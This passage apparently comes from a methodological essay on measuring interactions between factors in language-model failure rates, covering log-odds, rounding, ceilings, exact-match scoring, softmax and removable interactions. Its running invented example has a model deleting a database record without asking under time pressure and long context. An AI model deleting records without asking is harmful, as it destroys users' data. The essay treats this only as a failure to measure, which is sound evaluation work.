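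In their algebra, the bias near 50% is about −b0b1b2/8, where b0 is the log-odds for a case with average predictors. The compression formula, b1b2p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), reduces to the same expression when b0 is small. The approximation is inaccurate far from 50%. At 88% it gives −0.25, which has the right sign but is several times too large.

A hard floor had a similar effect. When Domingue and colleagues replaced all values of a continuous outcome below a cut-off with the cut-off, the linear model again produced false interactions, even with relatively few values at the floor. A Tobit model, which accounts for the floor, did not. Domingue and colleagues estimate that nearly 10% of participants in one published study of depressive symptoms were at such a floor.

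The interactions in the yes/no results are false only if log-odds are the right scale. In a two-by-two experiment, a linear model with an interaction term reproduces the four failure rates exactly, and its coefficient is the correct interaction in probability. If the simulated probabilities had been additive, the logistic model would have produced the false positives. Domingue and colleagues describe a genetic study of major depression in which the interaction between genes and trauma was significant in the linear model but not in the logistic one. Both results can be correct, because the linear model measures interaction in probability and the logistic model measures it in log-odds.

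### Rounding and cut-offs

Rounding also creates interactions, as in *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined whether language models treat people with two identities differently from what the separate identities predict. Models rated 10,000 invented Indian personas on 82 questionnaire items, each with four or five possible answers, and the researchers tested 738 pairs of identity values for departures from an additive prediction. The outcome is a rating, but the same arithmetic applies to failure rates.

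In their example, a persona has a hidden score of 2.2 on an item, and two identities each add 0.2. Either identity alone raises the score to 2.4, which still rounds to 2, but both together raise it to 2.6, which rounds to 3. The effects on the hidden score are additive, yet neither identity changes the rounded answer alone, and both together raise it by one category.

To measure how often this makes a test report interactions that don't exist, Rahul and colleagues built datasets from the real answers of three models, keeping the effect of each identity but removing all interactions. Their own method, Addis, fits an additive regression, measures how far each pair lies from its prediction, and compares that distance with datasets in which random sign flips have cancelled any interaction. They ran Addis and several published alternatives on the datasets they had built, and the table gives the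 share in which each method falsely flagged at least one interaction.

| Method | Continuous trait scores | Continuous item answers | Rounded item answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addis | 8.7% | 4.7% | 20.0% |
| Regression on each item, robust standard errors | 9.3% | 3.3% | 99.3% |
| Regression on each item, classical standard errors | 36.0% | 100% | 100% |
| MAIHDA (a multilevel model from epidemiology) | – | – | 96.7% |
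| PERMANOVA (a permutation test) | – | – | 73.3% |
| Single-attribute rule, shuffled identities | 100% | – | 100% |
| Single-attribute rule, sign flips | 2.7% | – | 5.3% |

The single-attribute rule flags a pair that lies further from the average than either identity alone, which additive effects can easily cause. With sign flips it rarely gives false positives, but on rounded answers it found only 5% of the moderate interactions that the researchers had planted, compared with 30% for Addis. The continuous and rounded datasets have different kinds of simulated noise, so the columns are not a strict before-and-after comparison. Still, robust regression on single items went from 3.3% to 99.3%, a jump too large to attribute confidently to the difference in noise.

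Rounding moved between 660 and 724 of the 738 pairs slightly off their additive predictions, but only 3.35 pairs per dataset, on average, moved far enough for Addis to be likely to detect them. The 20.0% for Addis leaves out flags on those pairs. Counting them doubles the rate to 40.0%, and the study's pre-registration, read literally, requires the higher figure. When the researchers kept the rounded noise but made the expected answers exactly additive, the rate for Addis fell back to 4.7%. So the extra flags came from interactions that exist in the rounded answers but not in the hidden scores.

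Noise explains why most of the shifts were tiny. The example with 2.2 and 2.6 has no noise, so the rounded answer jumps at 2.5. If hidden scores vary randomly around their mean with a standard deviation of half a category, the average rounded answer follows the mean hidden score almost exactly in the middle of the scale, and the interaction in the example shrinks from a whole category to less than a hundredth of one. Near the lowest and highest categories, the relationship between the two is still curved, however much noise there is.

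On the models' real answers, Addis flagged an average of 3.0% of the pairs on trait scores across 13 open models. The largest pairing in every model was gender identity with sexual orientation. The main interactions had the same direction in statistical models for ordered categories, which don't treat the answers as numbers, so rounding or a ceiling is unlikely to explain them. Rahul and colleagues advise confirming any other single flag in the same way.

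A pass mark rounds each grade to pass or fail. Kapetanovic and colleagues counted a grade of 4 or more as acceptance. Mentioning a low earlier score reduced the average grade by about the same amount in Llama-3.2-3B (0.25) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.23), but acceptance fell by 3.1 percentage points in Llama and 8.9 in Qwen. In Gemma-2-9B, the average grade fell by only 0.07, but acceptance fell by 5.7 points. The effect on acceptance depends on how many grades lie just above the pass mark. Exact-match scoring, which accepts an answer only if every part is right, also applies a cut-off.

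### Deterministic decoding and the spread of difficulty

Many evaluations run a model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). In principle, each test item then either passes every run or fails every run. Kapetanovic and colleagues examined a case in which GPT-4.1, at the point where it wrote its grade, assigned a probability of 93% to the digit 5 and 7% to the digit 4, yet the 100 baseline grades averaged 5.00. When the prompt mentioned a low earlier score, the probability of 4 rose to almost 100%. The 7% had not appeared in the baseline grades because, at temperature 0, the grade changes from 5 to 4 only when 4 becomes the more probable digit.

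Accuracy at temperature 0 is therefore the share of items with a positive margin. The margin is the log probability of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival. Suppose each of two factors lowers every item's margin by one unit. An item then fails if its original margin is below 0 with neither factor present, below 1 with one factor, and below 2 with both. The distribution of margins across the benchmark thus acts as the link function. The two factors' effects add in percentage points of failure if the margins are evenly spread, and in log-odds if the margins follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution.

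Here are three invented benchmarks of 100 items, each with 5 failures at baseline.

| Items with margin 0 to 1 | Items with margin 1 to 2 | Failure rates (neither, one, both) | Interaction in points | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5%, 15%, 25% | 0 | −0.57 |
| 2 | 40 | 5%, 7%, 47% | +38 | +2.11 |
| 40 | 2 | 5%, 45%, 47% | −38 | −2.66 |

The factors affect the model in the same way in all three benchmarks. In the second, most of the vulnerable items fail only when both factors are present, while in the third, one factor is enough to make them fail. An evaluator who swaps easy items for hard ones can therefore turn a large positive interaction into a large negative one without any change in the model. Real factors rarely lower every margin equally, so the interaction also depends on which items each factor affects most.

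### Pooling items with different failure rates

When runs are random and each item has its own failure rate, averaging over items can still create an interaction. In the Rasch model, which Luo and colleagues extend, the log-odds that a language model answers an item correctly are its overall ability plus the item's easiness. Other factors can contribute further terms to this sum. But benchmarks usually report average accuracy, and Luo and colleagues point out that averaging predicted probabilities differs from averaging log-odds.

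In a hypothetical benchmark with two equal-sized groups of items, the log-odds of failure start at −6 in one group and 0 in the other. Each of two factors adds 2 to every item's log-odds.

| | Neither factor | Either factor alone | Both factors | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 0.2% | 1.8% | 11.9% | 0 |
| Hard items | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 0 |
| All items | 25.1% | 44.9% | 55.1% | −0.48 |

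No item has an interaction in log-odds, but the pooled rates have one of −0.48. The first factor pushes the hard items close to their ceiling, so the second can add little there, and the easy items are still too near their floor to compensate. Pooling also shrinks the separate effects from 2 units to 0.89. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. It occurs here even though the experiment is balanced, with equal numbers of hard and easy items in every cell.

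The sign of the pooled interaction depends on where the items start. If every item starts 2 units higher, so that the groups start at −4 and +2, the same two factors produce a pooled interaction of +0.48.

Some scales behave predictably when items are pooled. If each factor multiplies every item's failure rate by the same number, it multiplies the pooled failure rate by that number too, and the same holds for success rates. In percentage points, the pooled interaction is always the average of the item interactions, though it may not match any of them. In the example, the pooled interaction is −9.7 points, the average of +8.6 for the easy items and −28.0 for the hard ones.

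To estimate the log-odds interaction within items, a researcher can run each item several times in each cell and give every item its own baseline in the regression. This works if the factors shift every item's log-odds by about the same amount, which is a strong assumption. Luo and colleagues found two 70-billion-parameter models with almost the same accuracy on 5,761 items, 64.97% and 64.85%. One did better on adjective order and the other on logical deduction, so a single easiness score per item did not capture how hard the item was for each model. Such a score may also fail to capture how time pressure or a long context changes an item's difficulty.

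## Removable and non-removable interactions

Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. If a factor raises the failure rate in one setting and lowers it in another, the interaction is non-removable, because every strictly increasing change of scale keeps the rates in the same order. For example, a ceiling can shrink the effect of time pressure to almost nothing, but it cannot turn an increase in the failure rate into a decrease.

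### Loftus's argument

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that a response probability is not interesting in itself. Psychologists measure how often people recall a word to learn about something they can't observe, such as the quality of the information in memory. They usually know only that better information leads to more correct answers, not the shape of the curve relating the two.

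In Loftus's example, people hold an item in memory for 5 or 20 seconds under one of two conditions. Recall is better in condition 1, and it declines over time in both conditions, but more steeply in condition 2. A typical research report would conclude that memory is better in condition 1, that it fades with time, and that forgetting is faster in condition 2. The first two conclusions hold for any increasing curve that relates the quality of information to recall, but the third depends on the curve's shape. Loftus drew four such curves. Under two of them, quality fell faster in condition 2. Under another it fell equally fast in both conditions, and under the last it fell more slowly in condition 2.

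For a language model, the latent propensity to fail takes the place of memory quality. If time pressure raises the failure rate, it raises the propensity. Whether it raises the propensity more in a long context than in a short one depends on the curve relating propensity to failure rate, which nobody has observed.

The curve can come from the process being studied rather than from the measurement. In *Buy three but get only two*, Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) imagine occasional runners who get a free race entry either a week or three months ahead, and who run either alone or with a friend. Having a friend adds one training run per week regardless of how early the entry arrives, so the effects on training are additive. But each extra run improves race time less than the one before. Running with a friend cuts race time from 30 to 25 minutes for people with a week's notice,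 and from 23 to 22 for those with three months'. Minutes are a perfectly good scale for race times. The interaction comes entirely from the curved relationship between training and speed.

Knowing that the curve bends only one way can rule out some interactions in propensity. Loftus found that knowing a curve is S-shaped is no better than knowing only that it increases, because an S bends both ways. Below 50%, the logit and probit curves get steeper as the propensity rises. If all four rates are below 50% and both factors raise the rate, a zero or negative interaction in percentage points therefore means that the interaction in propensity must be negative. For example, rates of 1%, 5%, 5% and 9% have no interaction in percentage points but one of −1.02 in log-odds. A positive interaction in percentage points, as in the database example, could have either sign in propensity.

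### Which two-by-two interactions a rescaling can remove

Suppose two factors each have two settings, and each factor changes the failure rate at both settings of the other. Then a strictly increasing rescaling of the failure rate can make their effects additive if and only if each factor either raises the rate at both settings of the other or lowers it at both.

To see that keeping direction is necessary, let g be a strictly increasing function that makes the effects add. Then

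g(p10) − g(p00) = g(p11) − g(p01).

The left side is the effect of the first factor without the second, and the right side is its effect with the second. Because g is strictly increasing, each side has the same sign as the corresponding difference in raw rates. The two sides are equal, so the two raw differences have the same sign. Rearranging the equation gives the same result for the second factor.

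An interaction can be removed if each factor changes the failure rate in the same direction at both levels of the other factor. If a factor lowers the rate, swapping the names of its two levels makes it raise the rate and changes only the sign of the interaction. We can therefore assume that both factors raise the rate, so p00 is the lowest of the four rates, p11 is the highest and the other two lie between them. Let g assign these rates the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in increasing order. The interaction is then 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0. If the two middle rates are equal, the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 work instead. Joining the points with straight lines and extending the first and last lines makes g strictly increasing over all possible rates.

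Geoffrey Iverson gives a similar proof in an appendix to the article by Garcia-Marques and colleagues. The values 0 to 3 are the ranks of the rates minus one, so replacing four rates with their ranks removes any removable interaction.

The altered database example, where the joint rate is 15%, has an interaction both in percentage points and in log-odds. Giving 1%, 5% and 15% the values 0, 1 and 2 removes it, as does raising every rate to the power of about 0.29. Neither scale has a theoretical justification, so calling an interaction removable is a weak claim. It means only that the order of the four rates is consistent with additive effects on some scale, which there may be no reason to use.

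The following invented rates have a non-removable interaction.

| | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | 5% | 20% |
| Time pressure | 10% | 12% |

Time pressure raises the failure rate by 5 percentage points in a short context and lowers it by 8 in a long one, perhaps because the model then skips optional clean-up in which it would have deleted something. The interaction is −8 − 5 = −13 points. Every increasing scale preserves the signs of the two effects, so the interaction is still a negative number minus a positive one, which is negative. Only its size depends on the scale, and in log-odds it is −1.35.

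### Interactions that do not cross

Psychologists often summarise the rule by whether the lines cross on a graph with one line for each level of a factor. Some interactions whose lines do not cross are still non-removable, as the classification in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) shows, although the same paper states that "all interactions that do not cross over can be transformed away".

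Whether the lines cross can depend on which factor is on the horizontal axis. In the last example, they cross if it's context but not if it's time pressure, so it's necessary to check both graphs. An interaction can also be non-removable when the lines touch without crossing. Suppose the failure rates are 5% with neither factor, 5% with time pressure alone, 10% with a long context alone and 20% with both. Time pressure has no effect in a short context and adds 10 percentage points in a long one. On any strictly increasing scale, the first effect is still zero and the second is still positive, so no such scale removes the interaction, although the lines don't cross in either graph.

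Loftus counted lines that touch as crossing. Wagenmakers and colleagues put interactions with touching lines in a separate class, "borderline nonremovable", because they depend on a simple effect being exactly zero. A non-significant difference does not show that the effect is zero, especially near a floor or ceiling.

When a failure requires two conditions together, no change of scale can remove the interaction, because neither condition has any effect without the other. A small experiment can make a removable interaction look the same. Suppose the true failure rates are 0.1% with neither factor, 1% with either alone and 9.2% with both, so that the factors' effects add on the log-odds scale. With 50 runs per cell, there is about a 35% chance of recording no failures in the first three cells, while the fourth would average between four and five. The failure would then appear to need both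 conditions, even though each factor alone multiplies the odds of failure by about ten.

Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest matching groups at the starting point, so that their lines touch there. To compare forgetting in older and younger people, a researcher first finds how much study time each person needs to recall half of a list after an hour, and then lengthens the delay. If the groups then recall different amounts, the interaction appears on every scale. A tester of language models could likewise choose tasks so that the failure rate without time pressure is the same in short and long contexts, and then add the pressure. However, the two sets of tasks would differ in other ways, and those differences might explain why one set is more sensitive to pressure.

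Wagenmakers and colleagues also examined how well psychologists knew about removable interactions.

- None of 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks mentioned that some interactions disappear under a change of scale. Three of the more advanced books they checked discussed it briefly.
- They showed 100 people, mostly graduate students and professors, made-up results with a conclusion about an underlying mental process. About half agreed with the conclusion when it rested on a removable interaction, and only four identified the problem.
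- The 2008 issues of the journal *Psychology and Aging* contained 66 significant two-by-two interactions. Only four were non-removable, while 20 were removable and 42 borderline. For almost half of the 66, the articles omitted some of the comparisons needed to tell, so Wagenmakers and colleagues judged from the graphs.

The survey is old, covers one field, and used a questionnaire given to people at one department and one seminar. Some newer textbooks do cover the subject. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 cases in which two variables have additive effects on the logarithm of the outcome. A regression on the logarithm finds no significant interaction (p = 0.57), but a regression on the outcome itself finds one.

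### When there is no interaction on any scale

A lack of interaction can depend on the scale too. A two-by-two table is free of interaction on every increasing scale only if at least one factor has no effect.

If both factors have an effect and the effects add on some scale, each factor has the same non-zero effect at both settings of the other. We can name the levels so that both factors raise the rate, which makes p11 the highest of the four rates. Stretching the scale above the second-highest rate, while leaving the rest unchanged, increases only the value for p11 and so creates a positive interaction. This generalises VanderWeele and Knol's point that two factors with effects must interact on either the additive or the multiplicative scale. Conversely, if time pressure has no effect in either context, its two simple effects are zero on every scale, and so is the interaction.

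The table shows how five sets of rates behave.

| Neither factor | Pressure alone | Long context alone | Both | Interaction in points | Interaction on other increasing scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 15% | +6 | Positive, zero or negative |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 9% | 0 | Positive, zero or negative |
| 5% | 10% | 20% | 12% | −13 | Always negative |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | +10 | Always positive |
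| 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% | 0 | Always zero |

*Semantic relatedness and the efficacy of retrieval practice*, a memory study, contains an example of a null result that depends on the measurement scale. People remembered more word pairs after testing themselves than after rereading, and more when the words were closely related. The two effects did not interact (p = 0.74), and a Bayesian analysis favoured the absence of an interaction by nearly 7 to 1. The study still rejects the conclusion that testing is equally effective for both kinds of pair, because both factors had large effects, which makes the missing interaction uninterpretable.

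### The smallest of the three effects

Garcia-Marques and colleagues show that the same problem applies to main effects. A two-by-two experiment yields two main effects and an interaction, and some change of scale can always remove the smallest of the three. To compare them fairly, write each as a difference between two pairs of cells:

A = p10 + p11 − p00 − p01

B = p01 + p11 − p00 − p10

I = p00 + p11 − p10 − p01.

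A and B are twice the usual main effects, and I is the interaction. Multiplying out gives

A² − I² = 4(p10 − p00)(p11 − p01).

The right side is positive exactly when the first factor keeps its direction. The same holds for B and the second factor, so the interaction is removable when it is smaller than both A and B. In the original database example, A and B are 20.5 points and I is 12.5, so the interaction is removable. The usual main effect is 10.25 points, and the right comparison for it is half the interaction, or 6.25. Comparing it with the full 12.5 would wrongly suggest that the interaction is not removable.

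Of the two main effects and the interaction, the smallest is always the one that compares the highest and lowest rates with the two middle rates. Replacing the rates with 0, 1, 2 and 3, in order from lowest to highest, makes that effect zero. In the example with rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 12%, the highest and lowest rates are the two cells without time pressure, so the removable effect is the main effect of time pressure. On average, time pressure lowers the failure rate by 1.5 percentage points but raises the log-odds of failure by 0.07. Whether time pressure makes this model safer on average therefore depends on the scale, but no order-preserving change of scale can remove the interaction.

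An experimenter who wants to establish an interaction can try to shrink one of the main effects. Garcia-Marques and colleagues describe a study of memory for word lists in which similar-sounding words and abstract words were both harder to remember, and the interaction was smaller than either main effect. The researchers repeated the experiment while participants said "the" over and over, which is known to eliminate the effect of similar sounds. The interaction remained and was no longer the smallest effect.

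### Larger tables and double cancellation

If both factors have three or more levels, an interaction may not be removable even when each factor's effect keeps the same direction. Loftus illustrates this with a three-by-three table, shown below with his numbers relabelled as failure rates.

| | Short context | Medium context | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Mild pressure | 45% | 50% | 65% |
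| Severe pressure | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Failures increase with pressure at every context length, and with context length at every level of pressure. No lines cross or touch. A rescaling could remove the interaction from any one two-by-two part of the table, but no single rescaling can remove the interactions from all of these parts at once.

Suppose one did. Each level of pressure and each length of context would then have a score, and the sum of the two scores would determine the failure rate. The rate for severe pressure in a medium context (70%) is higher than for mild pressure in a long context (65%), so

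severe + medium > mild + long.

The rate for mild pressure in a short context (45%) is higher than for no pressure in a medium context (35%), so

mild + short > none + medium.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling "mild" and "medium", which appear on both sides, leaves

severe + short > none + long.

But the table has 50% for severe pressure in a short context and 55% for no pressure in a long one, so the scores can't exist on any increasing scale. In measurement theory, double cancellation is the requirement that such comparisons be consistent. It is part of conjoint measurement, Duncan Luce and John Tukey's 1964 theory of when the order of the results is enough to justify adding effects.

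Lowering the 55% to 40% makes the interaction removable. The three levels of pressure can then be scored 0, 4 and 6, and the three lengths of context 0, 2 and 3. Adding the two scores for each cell puts all nine cells in the same order as their failure rates, and the two cells with a 50% failure rate get the same total.

The order of the rates also constrains the sizes of the latent effects. The two 50% cells show that going from mild to severe pressure adds as much as going from a short to a medium context. Severe pressure in a medium context produces more failures than mild pressure in a long one, so going from a medium to a long context must add less than either of those changes. A two-by-two table with a removable interaction provides no such information about the curve. With more levels, the effects could add on a narrower range of scales, so additivity becomes a stronger claim. The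 number of checks also grows, since a four-by-four table contains 16 three-by-three tables and longer chains of inequalities must be consistent as well.

### Tests for removability

The proofs treat the failure rates as known, but real experiments have sampling error, so a two-by-two experiment has to show statistically that a factor's effect reverses direction. *Testing Sign Agreement* (2026) develops tests of the hypothesis that several effects all point the same way. Rejecting that hypothesis is evidence that some effects are positive and others negative. With only two effects from separate cells, a simple version requires one significant increase and one significant decrease, each in a one-sided test.

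Showing that an effect reverses is harder than detecting an interaction. If an experiment with 100 runs per cell found that the failure rate rose from 5% to 10% in a short context and fell from 20% to 12% in a long one, the interaction of −13 points would be just significant at the 5% level (z = 2.05). But the one-sided p-values would be 0.09 for the increase and 0.06 for the decrease, so the reversal would remain unproven. With 200 runs per cell and the same rates, both changes would be significant.

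For larger tables, Tukey devised a partial test in 1949. He wanted to detect interactions in tables with a single observation per cell, where a full set of interaction terms would leave nothing from which to estimate the noise. His model adds one term to the row effects αi and column effects βj:

yij = μ + αi + βj + λαiβj + error.

The test is whether λ is zero. The product is a good choice because a gently curved scale produces interactions of roughly this shape. In the compression formula, for example, the interaction is the product of the two effects multiplied by a quantity that depends on the curve. If the product term accounts for most of the interaction in a large table, a curved scale is a plausible explanation. In a two-by-two table with two non-zero main effects, the product term always accounts for all of the interaction, so it cannot be used to tell whether the interaction is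 removable.

The approximation fails when the curve is irregular. In the version of Loftus's table with 40% in the corner, the product term accounts for only about 7% of the variation due to the interaction, even though rescaling can remove the interaction completely.

*The monotonic linear model* (2026) offers a more general procedure and attributes the limited use of Loftus's ideas to the previous lack of such a procedure. In this model, the effects of the factors add up to a latent quantity, as in logistic regression without an interaction term, but the curve relating that quantity to the outcome can be any increasing function. Fitting the model means finding the weights and curve whose predictions are closest to the observed rates. For the rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 12%, the best fit moves both short-context rates to almost exactly 7.5% and leaves the other two unchanged, because that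 is the smallest change that removes the reversal.

The misfit doesn't follow a standard statistical distribution, since it is zero whenever the sample rates fall in a permitted order. The analyst can instead estimate the p-value by simulating many experiments from the best-fitting additive model, refitting the model to each, and finding how often the misfit is at least as large as in the real data. A small p-value is evidence of a non-removable interaction, while a large one means only that the data are compatible with additive effects on some scale.

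The fitted curve is also informative if there are enough conditions. Dunn and Anderson (2023), in *Measurement of memory*, applied this kind of regression to three experiments on recognising words. The results were consistent with a model in which people recognise a word when its memory strength exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually assume that memory strength is normally distributed, but the distributions recovered by the regression were not normal.

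Leaving the curve unspecified can also make a theory very hard to reject. The Matroid Union's *Signed difference analysis* describes a related method that uses only the direction in which each outcome changes between conditions. Its example is a dispute over whether "remembering" a word from a list and "knowing" that it was there are different mental processes or different strengths of the same memory. The single-memory theory makes predictions about four response rates. Each rate can rise, fall or stay the same between two conditions, which gives 81 possible patterns, and the theory rules out only two. Earlier studies rejected the theory only by assuming a particular distribution of memory strength.

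Fitting a flexible curve can even hide real violations. Birnbaum (1982), in *On rescaling data to fit the model*, criticised a procedure that rescaled data to reduce the interaction and then tested whatever interaction was left. He gave the following example.

| Row | Original data | Rescaled data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| 2 | 5, 8 | 6, 8 |
| 3 | 6, 7 | 6, 8 |
| 4 | 9, 10 | 10, 12 |

In the original data, row 3 is higher than row 2 in the first column and lower in the second, so the interaction is non-removable. In the rescaled data, the effects add perfectly. The rescaling never reverses the order of two values, but it erases the reversal by giving 5 and 6 the same value and doing the same for 7 and 8. Repeating the experiment doesn't help if the same pattern appears every time.

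Requiring a strictly increasing scale does not solve the problem by itself, because such a scale can place 5 and 6 arbitrarily close together. The analyst has to measure misfit in the original units, where undoing the reversal means moving two of the observations by half a unit each, whatever the scale's shape.

Birnbaum also warned against relying on an overall test of fit, since enough data will reject any model that is even slightly wrong. This is a particular problem with language models, where another thousand runs may cost little. He recommended checking for the specific results that an additive model rules out, and designing experiments so that those results show whether an additive model can hold on any scale. He had done this in *Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions* (1974), where the order of people's judgements was enough to reject a theory that they average the traits in a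 description using fixed weights.

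## Token log-probabilities and scores that need every part right

Tests for removability treat the curve between a hidden quantity and a failure rate as unknown. For language models, part of that curve is known. A model writes one token at a time and computes a probability for each token it could write next, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

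This product is exact because each token's probability is conditioned on the earlier tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of an answer is the total of its tokens' log-probabilities.

### Exact match on a long answer

Exact-match scoring requires every token to be right. If a model gets each token right with probability q, given that the earlier ones are right, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability q^L. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, the per-token error rate is 0.1%, and each of two factors raises that rate by 0.2 percentage points.

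| | Per-token accuracy | Exact match | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 99.9% | 81.9% | 18.1% |
| Either factor alone | 99.7% | 54.8% | 45.2% |
| Both factors | 99.5% | 36.7% | 63.3% |

In log accuracy the interaction is −0.0008, practically zero, as in the null model that multiplies success probabilities. The first factor reduces accuracy by 27.0 percentage points and the second by only another 18.1, so the interaction in accuracy is +8.9 points. In log-odds it is +0.57. When effects add in log-odds, that scale removes the interactions created by ceilings and floors, but here it creates one. An analyst using log-odds would report that each factor weakens the other's effect, although their effects on every token add.

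The interaction in percentage points depends on answer length. With the same per-token accuracies and a 10-token answer, it is less than 0.04 points. An evaluator who asks for longer answers can therefore produce an interaction without changing how the factors affect each token.

Log accuracy shows no interaction in this example only because the factors add to the per-token error rate. The product rule doesn't guarantee this, since it describes only how tokens combine into an answer. If the factors added to the log-odds of a token error instead, the error rate with both factors would be 0.9% per token, exact match would be 16.5%, and log accuracy would have an interaction of −0.80.

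### Raw scores and the softmax

Inside the model, each possible next token first gets a raw score. Engineers call these scores logits, although they are not the log-odds of anything by themselves. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

P(a) = exp(s_a) / Σ exp(s_j).

The total is the same for every token, so it cancels when two tokens are compared:

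log P(a) − log P(b) = s_a − s_b.

If the effects of two factors add in the raw scores, they also add in the log-odds between any two tokens, but they generally don't add in the log-probability of a single token. That log-probability is the token's raw score, s_a, minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, and this logarithm is a nonlinear function of the scores.

The database example fits this pattern if the next token decides whether the model deletes the record or asks first, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The score for deleting starts 4.6 below the score for asking, and each factor raises it by 1.65. These scores produce the example's four failure rates, and the slight negative interaction in log-probability comes entirely from the softmax total.

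Log-odds can also be misleading when there are more than two options. Suppose the model can delete the record, ask first or decline the task, with raw scores of 0, 3 and 3. Time pressure lowers the score for asking by 3, and a long context lowers the score for declining by 3.

| | P(delete) | Log-odds, delete against ask | Log-odds, delete against everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 2.4% | −3 | −3.69 |
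| Time pressure | 4.5% | 0 | −3.05 |
| Long context | 4.5% | −3 | −3.05 |
| Both factors | 33.3% | 0 | −0.69 |
| Interaction | +26.7 points | 0 | +1.71 |

Each factor alone leaves one strong alternative to deletion, so it barely raises the deletion rate. Together the factors weaken both alternatives, and deletions become common. Their effects on the raw scores add exactly, but a logistic regression on the failure rate would show a large interaction, because the failure rate depends on how likely deletion is relative to all the alternatives combined.

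### Apparent jumps in ability

The best-known application of exact-match arithmetic is to "emergent" abilities, which researchers had reported as absent in small models and appearing suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of score. In their mathematical model, the average log-probability of the correct token improves smoothly as language models grow. If q is the per-token accuracy, the exact-match score on an answer of L tokens is roughly q^L, so on long answers it stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Token edit distance, the number of tokens that need correcting, is roughly L(1 − q) and improves gradually.

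They tested this by having four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on long answers jumped as the models grew, but edit distance on the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance, so their apparent scores of zero were partly due to having too few questions. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified appeared under one of two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. The paper acknowledges that token errors are not independent, and it doesn't conclude that sudden new abilities are impossible.

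The same model contains an interaction between model size and answer length. Suppose a larger model raises per-token accuracy from 50% to 90%. Accuracy on one-token answers rises by 40 points, and accuracy on five-token answers rises by 56, from 3% to 59%. Taking logarithms makes the difference larger, because the gain in log accuracy is five times as big for the longer answer. The formula for the log accuracy of a model with N parameters is

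log accuracy = −L × (N/c)^α,

where c and α are constants and α is negative. Length and size multiply in this expression, so their effects add only after a second logarithm, in log(−log accuracy). An analyst who knew that token probabilities multiply might still choose the wrong scale if one of the factors was the number of tokens.

### Multiple-choice scores

Multiple-choice accuracy needs a different explanation, because each question's score depends on a single comparison between options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how each step in calculating this score affects its correlation with training compute. The evaluator takes the log-probability of the correct option, converts it to a probability, divides by the total for all the listed options, and checks whether the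 correct option has the highest share. On a benchmark of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. After the division by the total, only about 40% of questions did, and the last step lowered the correlations further.

Multiple-choice accuracy is harder to predict because it depends on how probability is spread over the wrong options. If the correct one of four options has a probability of 0.4 and the others have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If a single wrong option has the remaining 0.6, the model answers incorrectly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had earlier removed jumps in another model family's performance by replacing accuracy with the Brier score, a squared-error measure. The later paper found that the Brier score does not restore predictability, since it also depends on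 the wrong options.

Multiple-choice accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one, so it is not a rescaling of the correct option's probability. Suppose a factor raises the probability of the correct option from 0.35 to 0.40 but raises that of the strongest wrong option from 0.25 to 0.45. The model's answer changes from right to wrong, which no increasing function of the correct option's probability could reproduce. This matters more for interactions than a curved scale does, because an interaction that no rescaling of accuracy can remove may be absent from the log-probability of the correct answer, and the reverse is also possible.

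### Replies and recent evidence on sudden change

Two replies accept the arithmetic but defend the strict score. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He also notes that on a task of transliterating text into phonetic symbols, the log-probability itself has a sharp kink. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares strict scoring to a hurdle, since an athlete's chance of clearing one metre rises sharply even when jump height improves steadily. The post argues that many real tasks, especially those requiring long reasoning, need every step to be right, and that the steps may not be known in advance. These are reasonable objections to calling a jump unimportant, but they don't make exact match a good scale for deciding whether two factors interact.

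Since then, researchers have found abrupt changes that a smooth score does not remove. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random starting points. In a task of repeating a sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very small for much of training, then jumped from one saved version of the model to the next. The jump coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. Copying the later version's attention patterns into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the jump came from a change inside the model rather than from the scoring.

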